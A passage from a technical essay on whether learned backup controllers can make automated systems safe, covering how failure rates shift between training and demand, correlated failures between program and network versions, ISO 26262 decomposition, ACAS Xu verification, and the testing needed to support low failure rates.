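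An earlier switch makes each demand on the backup easier. If the brakes came on at 60 m, the car would have almost 20 m to spare, but the backup would interrupt more often, usually when the primary would have coped. Designers who have trained a backup to steer round obstacles from 20 m want to use that ability, so they will tend to switch later, at the point where recovery is only just possible. Two backups with the same failure rate per demand may therefore differ greatly in skill if one has an earlier switch.

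### From failures in training to failures on demand

A simple bound relates the two failure rates. Let q(x) be the share of training states at x, p(x) the share of demands at x, and f(x) the chance that the backup fails from x. Then

failure rate in training = Σ q(x) f(x)

failure rate on demand = Σ p(x) f(x) = Σ [p(x)/q(x)] × q(x) f(x)

The ratio p(x)/q(x), called the density ratio, measures how much more common a state is among demands than in training. Let M be its largest value. Replacing every ratio in the sum with M can only make the sum larger, so

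failure rate on demand ≤ M × failure rate in training

The training rate here should be measured on fresh states from the training distribution, because a network may do better on the exact states it was trained on.

Suppose a backup fails from 0.01% of training states, and all those failures occur on snowy bends, which make up 0.1% of the training states. The backup therefore fails from 10% of the snowy-bend states. If the primary is also bad at snowy bends, they might supply 20% of the demands on the backup. The backup would then fail on 10% of that 20%, or 2% of all demands, which is 200 times its failure rate on training states. That factor of 200 is the density ratio for snowy bends, 20% divided by 0.1%.

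The 2% figure assumes that demands are spread across the region as the training states are. If the primary's errors led only to the states from which the backup fails, the ratio would be 2,000 and the backup would fail on 20% of demands. If some demands came from states that never appeared in training, the ratio would be infinite and the bound would not limit the failure rate. The state x must also include everything that affects recovery. If it described the car but left out the road surface, the ratio could look reassuring even though the backup had been trained only on dry roads.

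Engineers can limit the ratio by adding states from recorded takeovers to the training data. If these states make up a share w of the training data and follow the activation distribution, q(x) is at least w × p(x) everywhere, so the ratio cannot exceed 1/w. For example, if a tenth of the training states come from takeovers, the failure rate on demand is at most ten times the rate in training. In the snow example, the added states would raise the backup's measured failure rate from 0.01% to about 0.2% before any further training. This reveals a weakness that more training on those states may reduce. However, the limit holds only for the primary and switch that produced the takeovers.

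### When engineers change the primary

Retraining the primary can raise the backup's failure rate without causing more accidents. Suppose the backup in the snow example faces 1,000 demands a year, 200 of them on snowy bends, and fails on 20 of the snowy ones. Engineers then improve the primary everywhere except in snow, and the other 800 demands fall to 80. The backup still fails on 20 demands, but now out of 280, so its failure rate rises from 2% to 7% although the backup itself has not changed.

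A change can also make the system more dangerous even though the backup takes over less often. Suppose a new primary halves the demands on ordinary roads from 800 to 400, but takes snowy bends faster, which doubles the demands there from 200 to 400. Total demands fall from 1,000 to 800, but failures rise from 20 to 40. Engineers who judged the new primary by how rarely it needed the backup would approve it.

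Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) show in *Neural Simplex Architecture* how quickly the demands can change. Their system retrained its primary whenever the backup was in control. At each step of a takeover, it simulated the action the primary would have taken and gave the primary a large penalty if that action would have made recovery impossible. They tested this on a simulated rover that had to cross a field of 12 obstacles, with a verified backup that braked to a stop and then moved off in a safe direction.

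The backup took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, and the primary received about 71,000 updates from the time the backup was in control. The researchers then tested versions of the primary alone from the same 1,000 starting points. The original version would have triggered a takeover in 100 runs and the final version in 8. The final version also reached its target in 970 runs, compared with 865 for the original. Learning from takeovers improved the primary more than three million further samples of ordinary training did. The obstacles stayed in the same places, so part of the gain may come from the primary learning that layout.

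The rover's backup was verified, so the change in demands did not affect safety. A learned backup could be at its worst in the 8 remaining takeovers, and its record on the other 92 would be poor evidence of how it handles those 8.

How the primary learns from a takeover also matters. In a test with an inverted pendulum, Phan and colleagues compared two ways of recording a dangerous action in the training data. When they replaced the action with the backup's safe one, the trained primary still made an unrecoverable move in all 1,000 test runs. When they kept the dangerous action and penalised it, the primary made none. A primary trained the first way would depend on its backup constantly.

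### When a safety case survives a new primary

The classic Simplex guarantee holds for any primary. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, set out what this requires when the system has to estimate its state from imperfect sensors. ("Generator" is their word for whatever proposes the actions.) Engineers can replace the primary without a new safety argument if three conditions hold:

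- Before each decision, the system computes a set of permitted actions, and with high probability every action in the set leaves a recovery possible.
- The primary has no route to the controls except through this set.
- The backup has a certificate that limits its residual risk whichever primary is in use.

The chance of a violation is then at most

Γ + Σ εₜ + η

where Γ is the chance that the true state ever falls outside the range the system has estimated, εₜ is the chance that the set at step t contains an action not proved safe across that range, and η is the risk left over in the backup's certificate. No term depends on the primary. If a deterministic program permits only actions that are safe in every state within the estimated range, each εₜ is zero.

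The first condition concerns the whole set because a primary may try several actions. Suppose a check wrongly accepts 5% of dangerous actions, and its errors are independent. A primary that keeps proposing dangerous actions after each rejection will get one through 40% of the time within 10 attempts and 92% of the time within 50, compared with 5% for a single attempt. Planners that use language models often propose many candidates, so replacing an older primary with such a planner could defeat the check even if the check is unchanged.

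The paper is a draft (version 0.5) with no experiments, so it doesn't show how large these terms would be on a real machine. Its proof of the bound is short and mostly adds up the probabilities of the ways the argument could fail. The formula is therefore easier to accept than its practical value, which depends on certificates that the draft assumes.

The third condition rules out a learned backup supported only by a test record. A certificate for every possible primary has to allow for one that always leads to the backup's worst state. In the snow example, the backup failed 2% of the time with the old primary, but the relevant failure rate for such a certificate would be at least 10% and could be 100%. Black-Box Simplex avoids this problem because the system always holds a recovery plan that has passed its check, whichever primary is in use.

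### Situations that are hard for both policies

Even if the primary doesn't change, the backup may do worse on real demands than in its own tests, because some situations are harder than others for any design. The same variation in difficulty is behind Littlewood and Rushby's covariance term. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) worked out the effect for software in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, when engineers hoped to make programs reliable by writing several versions and combining their outputs by vote.

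Applied to policies, their model gives each situation x a difficulty θ(x), the share of all the policies a given process might produce that would fail there. For networks, the process might be one training method run with different random seeds. Two policies from the same process fail independently in any one situation, so both fail there with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all situations gives

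P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the answer under independence. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every situation is equally hard.

Suppose 99% of situations are easy and each policy fails in 0.01% of them, while the other 1% are hard and each policy fails in 10% of them. Overall, each policy fails in about 0.11% of situations. But 91% of the primary's failures happen in hard situations, where the backup fails 10% of the time, so when the primary fails, the backup also fails about 9% of the time. Both fail in about 1 situation in 10,000, which is about 80 times as often as if their failures were independent.

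Here, the backup's narrow job is no reason to trust it more. The system calls the backup when the primary fails, so most of the situations it handles come from the hard 1%. Even an accurate test of the backup across all situations would understate its failure rate on demand by a factor of about 80.

The example assumes that the same situations are hard for both policies, which may be false if the backup has a different task. Fog would be hard for both. But a junction where nobody can tell which driver will give way is hard for a policy that has to get through it, and may be easy for one that only has to stop.

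### Knight and Leveson's experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 programs from the same specification, without discussing it with one another. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. Before entering the experiment, each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests.

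The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a program they had tested extensively. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 results was wrong. Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%.

Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, about 126 inputs would have caused more than one to fail. The difference was 100 standard deviations, so chance could not explain it.

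In these results, the programs' individual failure rates did not predict which pairs would work as primary and backup. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs. Version 20, from California, failed on fewer than 1 input in 1,000, but its failures included all 323 of version 8's, so as version 8's backup it would have failed every time it was needed. Version 12 failed on 427 inputs and version 9 on 53, with no overlap, so either would have handled every input the other failed on.

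Some shared failures came from the same misunderstanding. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not after a computer rounds the numbers. Others, checking whether three points lay on a line, accounted for an angle of zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which earlier researchers had used and corrected.

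Supporters of multi-version programming, led by Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, objected that the students had followed no strict development process, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that their own experiments had found few identical faults. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA studies that reported failure rates. They also pointed out that counting identical faults was the wrong test, because different faults can make programs fail on the same input. The reply gives one side of the dispute, but it cites a NASA study whose team included one of the critics. That team ran 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 inputs and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

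In Knight and Leveson's experiment, redundancy made the system much more reliable. Groups of three programs voting together failed on about 0.004% of inputs, compared with 0.07% for single programs. But the improvement was smaller than it would have been if the programs had failed independently.

### Do trained networks make the same mistakes?

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with programs written by AI. They gave the original specification to 23 language models through five coding systems and asked for programs in three languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the acceptance tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. The researchers traced many of the shared failures to parts of the specification that were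 ambiguous or especially hard.

Voting still reduced failures. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average and a group of three on 131, and more than two thirds of the possible groups never failed. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, however, the average group would have failed on only about 0.3 inputs. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes measuring redundancy by the share of the expected improvement that voting delivers. By a similar calculation, these groups achieved about two thirds of the reduction expected under independence, but they still failed some 400 times as often as they would have if failures were independent.

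Studies of language models answering questions also find shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that they often chose the same wrong answer, especially if they came from the same company or shared a basic design. Two models with no publicly known connection gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed. More accurate models made more similar errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend using a measure that adjusts for the agreement expected from accuracy alone.

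In that study, errors were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty explains little of the trend. The Eckhardt and Lee calculation assumes that two policies fail independently in situations of equal difficulty, but networks that learned the same misconception violate that assumption. If the backup failed in half of the hard situations where the primary failed, instead of a tenth, it would fail in about 45% of all situations where the primary failed.

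The overlap is sometimes smaller. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) gave five language models 500 practical calculations and compared which problems each pair solved. The correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.65. If two models each fail on 10% of problems, the second would solve 56% of the problems the first fails on at a correlation of 0.38, and 31% at 0.65. That makes it a useful backup, but both figures are far below the 90% of problems it solves overall.

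A switch also has to identify which model is right. For 98.4% of the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly. A majority vote was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A switch that relies on agreement between models would accept many of those wrong answers.

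None of these studies tested a pair of control policies. Language models learn from much of the same text, and their developers copy one another's methods. A primary and a backup for one robot may have even more in common, since the same team often trains both in the same simulator. But the two policies usually have different tasks, while the models in these studies all answered the same questions. The studies are good evidence that separate training does not make failures independent, but they don't show how strongly the two policies' failures would be correlated in a particular robot.

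### Building policies that fail differently

Designers can try to make the two policies fail in different situations. Littlewood and Miller's *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends the difficulty model to versions produced by different methods, for which different situations may be hard. The variance in the model then becomes the covariance in Littlewood and Rushby's formula, and that covariance can be negative.

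The two policies in the earlier example each fail in 10% of hard situations and 0.01% of easy ones. If a different 1% of situations is hard for each, most of the primary's failures happen in situations that are easy for the backup. The backup then fails on only about 0.02% of the primary's failures, compared with 0.11% if their failures were independent. A policy with a mediocre overall record could therefore be an excellent backup if its weaknesses are in different situations from the primary's.

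Vehicle designers usually seek this difference by using separate sensors. Low sun can blind a camera without affecting radar. If the sensor readings are identical in a safe state and a dangerous one, no policy can tell the states apart, however it is trained. Wan and colleagues prove that, in this case, a check that permits an action 90% of the time in the safe state must also permit it at least 90% of the time in the dangerous one. Adding a sensor that distinguishes the two states removes this limit.

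*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) shows how much less testing is needed if sensors are assumed to fail independently. The paper describes the safety work behind a BMW system that drives in motorway traffic jams while the driver looks away. In a simplified example, a car brakes when at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times respectively. If their failures are independent, the combined system misses about 1 pedestrian in 90,000. To support the same estimate by testing the system as a whole, engineers would need about 100,000 successful stops, so assuming independence cuts the testing by 99%.

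The saving depends on the sensors failing independently, and the 1,000 encounters could hardly reveal whether they do. Suppose one pedestrian in 10,000 is invisible to all three sensors, perhaps because of heavy spray. The true failure rate would then be about ten times the estimate, but a sample of 1,000 encounters would have only a 10% chance of including such a case. Werling and colleagues call the calculation that assumes independence a first analysis and treat dependence separately. They accept that using different kinds of sensor reduces common causes of failure but does not eliminate them.

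Besides weather, common causes include software and calibration faults. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that software can delay or freeze data from several sensors before the system combines them. A calibration error can shift the apparent position of everything around the car while each sensor still seems to work normally. Fault trees, a common way to calculate the chance of a system failure from the chances of basic faults, can hide such links because they treat the basic faults as independent. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (2025) illustrates this assumption with two redundant sensors.

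Engineers can also vary the method. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) uses several different networks to recognise objects and a fallback that involves no learning. The fallback groups the points from a laser scanner and fits simple shapes to them, such as a rectangle for a car or a cylinder for a pedestrian. It takes over when a monitor detects an object unlike those in the networks' training data. Because the fallback has no training data, it cannot share a gap in the networks' data. But if the networks also use the laser scanner, dirt on the scanner could affect both.

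Training two learned policies on different data and for different objectives could help in a similar way. Engineers might train the primary on ordinary journeys and the backup on near-collisions from another simulator, and reward the backup only for reaching safety. But both policies would still have to locate the obstacle, and if they used the same perception network, they would share its mistakes.

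Later improvements can make the two policies more alike again. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version of a program more reliable but may leave the versions more alike. The same could happen if engineers retrained both policies on every recorded incident. Each would fail less often, but a larger share of the remaining failures might be common to both. The system would probably still be safer, since reducing the number of failures can matter more than reducing their overlap, but the backup would successfully handle a smaller share of the main policy's failures.

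### Dividing a safety requirement between channels

Engineers of self-driving cars have designed architectures hoping that the components will fail in different ways. In a Primary/Guardian/Fallback design, the primary proposes a path, the guardian decides whether it is acceptable, and the car follows the fallback's path if the guardian rejects the primary's. Werling and colleagues liken BMW's design to this one. TTTech Auto's *E/E Architectures on the Way to Level 4* describes a similar proposal by Kopetz, in which a separate decision system makes the final choice.

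The attraction is that no single failure among the three can send the car down a dangerous path. There are three ways for it to happen, and each needs at least two failures:

- the primary's path is dangerous and the guardian accepts it;
- the primary's path is dangerous, the guardian rejects it, and the fallback's path is dangerous too;
- the primary's path is safe, but the guardian rejects it and the fallback's path is dangerous.

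If each component fails in 0.11% of situations, independently of the others, the car takes a dangerous path in fewer than 4 situations in a million. With the easy and hard situations from the earlier example, it does so in about 280 in a million. Even if the guardian never made a mistake, the primary and the fallback would still fail together in 100 situations in a million. The design therefore has to assume that no two components often fail in the same situation, and that whatever carries out the guardian's decision works every time.

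ISO 26262, the main international standard for faults in vehicle electronics, has rules for dividing a requirement in this way. It grades safety requirements from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest. A lower grade, QM, is for functions that need only ordinary quality control. A component normally inherits the highest grade of the requirements it serves. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains an exception called decomposition, which lets engineers give components lower grades if each could meet the original requirement alone and they are sufficiently independent. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) notes that each component keeps the original grade without that independence.

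*Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) gives two example designs for a car that must follow a safe path at grade D, the strictest grade. The first uses three complete driving channels, each at grade B, and a voter at grade D. The second has a full-featured primary channel at grade QM and a simpler safety channel at grade D. The second design follows the same reasoning as Simplex, so a learned backup in the safety channel would have to meet grade D itself. In the first design, grade B is enough for each channel only if the channels fail independently.

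Engineers use dependent failure analysis to look for links between channels, such as a shared power supply or common software. An industry working group described in Fraunhofer's *Safetronic 2024* favoured a design with a doer, a checker and a fallback, partly because it suits decomposition, but called sufficient independence between the parts a key challenge. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that the most demanding applications require.

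A learned backup also raises a problem that the decomposition rules do not cover. ISO says that the part of the standard containing these rules does not address the nominal performance of electronic systems, meaning how well they work when nothing has broken. A network that fails to detect a pedestrian may have no fault in its hardware or code. A second standard, ISO 21448, deals with such shortcomings, but Werling and colleagues find it vague on how to turn an acceptable accident rate for the whole car into a target for each component. Two networks on separate computers with separate power supplies could therefore satisfy the fault analysis and still fail to detect the same pedestrian.

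## Is a backup cheaper to check?

A weakness shared by the primary and the backup does less harm if engineers find it before the system goes into service. Defenders of learned backups expect weaknesses to be easier to find in a backup, because it has a narrow job and few outcomes to avoid. Engineers can look for weaknesses by proof or by testing. The best evidence on proof comes from ACAS Xu, the collision avoidance system whose networks served as the backup in the F-16 study of Black-Box Simplex.

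### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu gives no advisories until another aircraft, called the intruder, comes within about ten nautical miles. It then gives one of five advisories every second: no turn, or a left or right turn at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. The 45 networks replace an early version of the system's table of advisories and are about 1,000 times smaller.

Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory (five possibilities) and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation (nine possibilities). Its five inputs are the distance to the intruder, the intruder's direction and heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. Each network has 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters, which is tiny by current standards. These networks are about as well suited to verification as a learned backup could be, because they are small, they have few inputs, and a table already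 lists the advisories they should give.

### One output and a whole encounter

The first proofs about these networks concerned single outputs. One such property is that the network advises a turn whenever the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. This claim covers infinitely many combinations of distance, speed and heading, so testing examples can disprove it but never prove it. A verifier, a program that proves such claims, instead calculates limits on the network's output over a whole region of inputs.

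Suppose a network takes an input x between 0 and 1 and subtracts one copy of x from another, so the output is always 0. A simple verifier that tracks only the range of each value can show only that the output lies between −1 and 1. Splitting the range of x in half and checking each half separately tightens the limits to −0.5 and 0.5. Better verifiers also track how values depend on one another, so they would get 0 immediately, but they too have to split on harder problems. The computation needed for splitting grows quickly with the number of inputs. Cutting each input's range into ten pieces gives 100,000 regions for five inputs and a trillion for twelve.

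The earliest proofs for ACAS Xu took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Verifiers have since become much faster. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2026 competition gave verifiers 116 seconds for each of 186 such questions about the ACAS Xu networks. Another way to save time is to analyse a smaller copy of the network. Xiang and Shao (2022), in *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks*, calculate a limit on how far the copy's outputs can differ from the original's. If the copy's outputs stay further than that from every forbidden value, the original is safe.

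Even a complete set of such proofs would not show that the aircraft stay apart. A network that must advise a turn when an intruder is straight ahead could alternate between left and right every second. This would satisfy the property, but the aircraft would continue almost straight towards the intruder. To rule out a collision, a proof has to cover the whole encounter, including how the aircraft moves after each advisory and what the networks advise next.

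### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, attempted a proof of this kind. They counted a collision whenever the aircraft came within 500 ft horizontally with no vertical separation. Their assumptions favoured the system. The intruder flew straight at constant speed, the protected aircraft kept a constant speed and followed every advisory immediately and exactly, and the sensors made no errors. They also checked for collisions only once per second. A real system faces worse conditions, but it should at least be safe in these.

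Their method changes the system slightly by rounding positions, speeds and headings to a grid before the networks run. All the states in one grid cell then lead to the same advisory, so a single run of the network settles the whole cell. This works for a network of any size or design, because the method never analyses what happens inside it. The proof then runs backwards in time:

1. Divide all possible collisions into small groups, according to the positions, speeds and headings of the aircraft and the last advisory.
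2. For each group, calculate exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. Run the networks on those earlier states and keep only the ones in which they would have given that advisory.
4. Repeat from the states that remain. If none remain, that group of collisions cannot happen. If the search gets back to a state where the intruder is still out of range, it has found a complete path to a collision.

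Whenever the search found such a path, Bak and Tran replayed it with the original networks, without rounding. If the aircraft then stayed apart, they made the grid finer and tried again.

On the full range of speeds, the coarsest grid gave about 1.27 million groups. The search did not have to go through them all, because it usually took less than a minute to find a collision that also happened with the original networks. In one case, a fast intruder was approaching from behind, and the protected aircraft was already moving clear of its path. The backup networks turned the aircraft back, causing a collision that would not have happened without them.

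In another case, the advice changed from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision. At that moment, the intruder's direction passed from −180 to 180 degrees. Both numbers mean directly behind, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause of the collision.

These collisions were physically avoidable. Even if the fastest intruder (1,200 ft/s) and the slowest protected aircraft (100 ft/s) approach head-on, they take about 47 seconds to meet from the edge of the system's range. The slow aircraft flies 4,700 ft in that time, which leaves ample room to get 500 ft away from the intruder's path.

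Many of the collisions involved a slow protected aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried again with the protected aircraft restricted to speeds of 1,000–1,200 ft/s. This time the proof succeeded for the version with rounding, covering 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. When they lowered the speed range to 950–1,000 ft/s, they again found a collision, at 964 ft/s, which the original networks also failed to prevent.

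The proved speeds are of little practical use because nearly all of them are above the range that the standards for the finished system cover. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that the standards cover speeds up to 600 knots, or about 1,013 ft/s. Bak and Tran also proved the rounded version safe at one pair of much lower speeds, 200 and 185 ft/s, in about a minute, but that proof does not cover the speeds around them.

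Both proofs apply only to the version with rounding. Engineers could install the rounding step along with the networks, so that the proofs cover the system in the aircraft. Bak and Tran expect this to reduce performance slightly.

These results support the claim that a narrow backup is easier to check. The search covered every encounter allowed by the assumptions, and nobody could do the same for a primary policy that flies whole missions using camera images. But the search found the backup unsafe, even though other researchers had proved several properties of its outputs. The check was possible because the networks are small and do a narrow job, but that didn't make them likely to pass. The study covers only an early prototype, and it doesn't establish whether the original table would have avoided the same collisions.

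### What random testing missed

Bak and Tran also tested the networks in simulated random encounters, with the same ideal assumptions. They ran 100 batches with both aircraft at the same altitude and 100 with the aircraft closing vertically. Each batch had 1.5 million encounters, the number that earlier researchers had used to evaluate the networks.

| | Same altitude | Closing vertically |
|---|---|---|
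| Average collisions per batch | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Fastest protected aircraft in a collision, random tests | 452 ft/s | 343 ft/s |
| Fastest protected aircraft in a collision, backward search | 882 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

An average of 0.07 over 100 batches means about seven collisions, so at least 93 batches contained none. An engineer who ran a single batch with the aircraft closing vertically would probably have found nothing wrong. The random tests were also misleading about which intruder speeds were dangerous. In all 150 million encounters at the same altitude, no collision involved an intruder slower than 928 ft/s, but the search found a collision with an intruder flying at 390 ft/s.

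Unlike the search, the random tests give an estimate of how often the networks fail. At the same altitude, they failed in about 1 encounter in 88,000. That might be acceptable if the aim is fewer collisions than without the system, but it is not enough for a guarantee that holds with any primary. The estimate also depends on how the researchers chose the encounters. They spread the speeds evenly over the whole range, but speeds in real traffic are not evenly spread.

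### Storing the network's mistakes

If a correct table already exists, engineers can correct a network's mistakes without analysing the network. A Safety Net is a neural network combined with a small table of correct answers for the inputs it gets wrong. Engineers train the network to reproduce the full table, run it on every entry, and store the correct answer in the small table wherever the network's answer differs. In operation, a program looks in the small table first and uses the network only if it finds no entry there. The combined system therefore agrees with the full table on every entry, even if the network is poor, though a worse network needs a larger table of corrections.

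Christensen and colleagues built Safety Nets for HCAS, which advises turns, and VCAS, which advises climbs and descents. Both are simplified, open-source systems inspired by early prototypes of ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xu.

| | HCAS (turns) | VCAS (climbs and descents) |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Entries in the full table | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Entries the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
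| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total memory | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

For VCAS, the 2.23% of entries that the networks get wrong take up more than 99% of the memory. Even so, both systems would fit in a current flight computer with 512 MB of memory. Christensen and colleagues compare them with a table-only version of ACAS X, which needs at least 4 GiB.

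That comparison overstates the saving because HCAS and VCAS are much simpler than ACAS X. Each entry in their full tables needs only one advisory, which fits in one byte, so a plain list of the correct advisories would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, less than the Safety Nets. The researchers estimate that more compact storage could reduce the VCAS Safety Net to about 20 MiB, but a plain list could also be packed more tightly. The method may save more on a full-sized system, whose tables would be up to 10,000 times larger. Christensen and colleagues present their results as a demonstration of the method and warn against using them to estimate the size of a certified system.

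The guarantee covers only the grid points listed in the full table, and the system rounds every real situation to the nearest one. The original tables instead blend the values of neighbouring points, so their advice can differ from the Safety Net's between points. An earlier Safety Net covered continuous regions, but only for one fixed pair of speeds. The guarantee is also only that each single output agrees with the table, so if following the table's advice would lead to a collision, following the Safety Net's would too.

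Most learned backups have no such table. Engineers train a network to recover a quadrotor near a ceiling, for example, because nobody has worked out the right action for every state. A Safety Net can make a network match a known solution, but it can't correct a network that was trained without one.

### How large a network can engineers verify?

The 2026 competition included networks far larger than those of ACAS Xu, but the questions about the largest ones were much narrower. Ladner and colleagues list the following examples, among others.

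| Network | Claim to prove | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | Holds in every state within set limits | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 |
| ACAS Xu | Suitable advisory throughout a region | 13,000 | 5 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | Small changes to one image leave its label the same | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | Small changes to one image leave its label the same | 138 million | About 150,000 |

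The best verifier settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main part of the competition, either with a proof or with a counterexample. Verifiers could not necessarily answer every question about a network in the list, and they can still fail on image classifiers far smaller than VGGNet16. In a separate test, the competition's best verifier had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 questions about six such classifiers. It ran out of time on 5% of the questions overall and on 14% of those about one classifier.

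The claims about images concern a single picture and others almost identical to it. Such a proof would show that a car recognises the pedestrian in one photograph even if every pixel changes slightly. A safety proof for a backup has to cover every pedestrian it might meet, and nobody can write down which combinations of pixels show a pedestrian. The first row of the table is therefore the better guide for a backup, because its claims cover every state within the limits. The networks in that row have at most six inputs.

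Engineers also have to trust the verifiers, which make mistakes. The organisers recorded wrong answers or missing counterexamples from eight of the thirteen verifiers, including one from the winner. They recorded no errors from the runner-up, Vibecheck, most of which was written by an AI coding system. The organisers hope eventually to require each verifier to output a proof that another program can check. Engineers would then have to trust only the checking program.

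Proofs about moving systems are even more limited. In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) trained controllers specifically to make them verifiable. They first proved safety for a few steps from a chosen set of starting states, then gradually extended the proof as training continued. When one controller could not cover all the starting states, they trained more and divided the states among them.

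The safety proofs covered 50 to 80 steps on four simulated tasks with three to six state variables, but only 15 steps for a quadrotor with twelve. Controllers trained by six other methods did worse, with proofs of at most 4 steps for the quadrotor. The more provable controller performed worse on one task, keeping a car in its lane, where it scored 214 points compared with 383 for the best of the others. The proofs also rely on networks that approximate how each vehicle moves.

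Wu and colleagues tested the quadrotor's controllers from ten million starting states and found no violation in 500 steps, so the quadrotor was probably safe for much longer than anyone could prove.

A short proof is more useful for a backup than for a primary, because a backup only has to reach a base set, while a primary may have to operate for hours. If a 15-step proof showed that every path ended in a base set, it would also cover all later time. Wu and colleagues did not prove this, and 15 steps may be too few. Recoveries in PS2-RL could take up to two seconds, or 100 steps, although step lengths may differ between the two studies.

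### How many successful demands are enough?

When a backup is too complex for a proof, engineers have to test it. Let p be the highest chance of failure on a demand that they can accept. If the true chance were p, the probability of n independent demands without a failure would be (1 − p)ⁿ. If it were higher than p, such a run would be even less likely. Engineers can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the true chance is below p once they have seen a run that would happen at most 5% of the time if the chance were p:

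(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. So a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 demands needs about 3,000 successes in a row.

The rule allows no failures. A test planned to allow one failure would need about 4.7/p demands instead. If engineers retrain the network after a failure, they have to start counting again, because the earlier successes came from a different network. Retraining to fix one recovery can also spoil others.

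With a failure rate of 1 in 88,000, the ACAS Xu networks would have about a 97% chance of getting through a test of 3,000 random encounters at the same altitude without a collision. Passing would support the correct conclusion that they fail in fewer than 1 in 1,000 such encounters. Testing and proof give different answers here because the test can show only that failures are rare, while a proof would have to rule them out.

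### Waiting for demands or staging them

Suppose a delivery robot's backup has to act once every 1,000 hours of operation, and the owner wants no more than one accident per million hours. If the switch never misses a danger, the backup may fail at most once in every 1,000 times it is used. By the rule above, engineers need to see it succeed about 3,000 times in a row to show that it meets this limit.

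If they wait for these demands to arise in service, they will need 3,000 × 1,000 hours, or 3 million hours, which is more than 340 years for one robot. If they ignore the backup and count accidents instead, they will need the same 3 million hours, all without an accident, to support a rate below one per million hours with 95% confidence.

When engineers test a backup by waiting for real demands, the testing time doesn't depend on how often those demands occur. Let r be the number of demands per hour and λ the highest acceptable number of accidents per hour. The backup's chance of failing on each demand must then be below λ/r, and showing this takes 3r/λ demands without a failure. Demands arrive at a rate of r per hour, so the wait is 3/λ hours, and r cancels out. If demands are rarer, the backup can fail on a larger share of them, but engineers have to wait longer for each one. A backup's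 narrow job therefore saves no testing time with this method.

Checking a backup takes less time because engineers can create demands deliberately. If a staged demand takes two minutes, including the time to reset the robot, 3,000 of them take 100 hours. Engineers also have to measure how often demands arise in ordinary operation, but this is much easier than waiting for accidents. For example, if they saw 10 demands in 10,000 hours, they could say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1.7 per 1,000 hours. To allow for a rate that high, they would need about 5,100 staged successes, which take 170 hours. (The two 95% claims together give at least 90% confidence in the result.) The whole programme takes about 10,200 hours instead of 3 million, because it measures two fairly common events instead of one very rare one.

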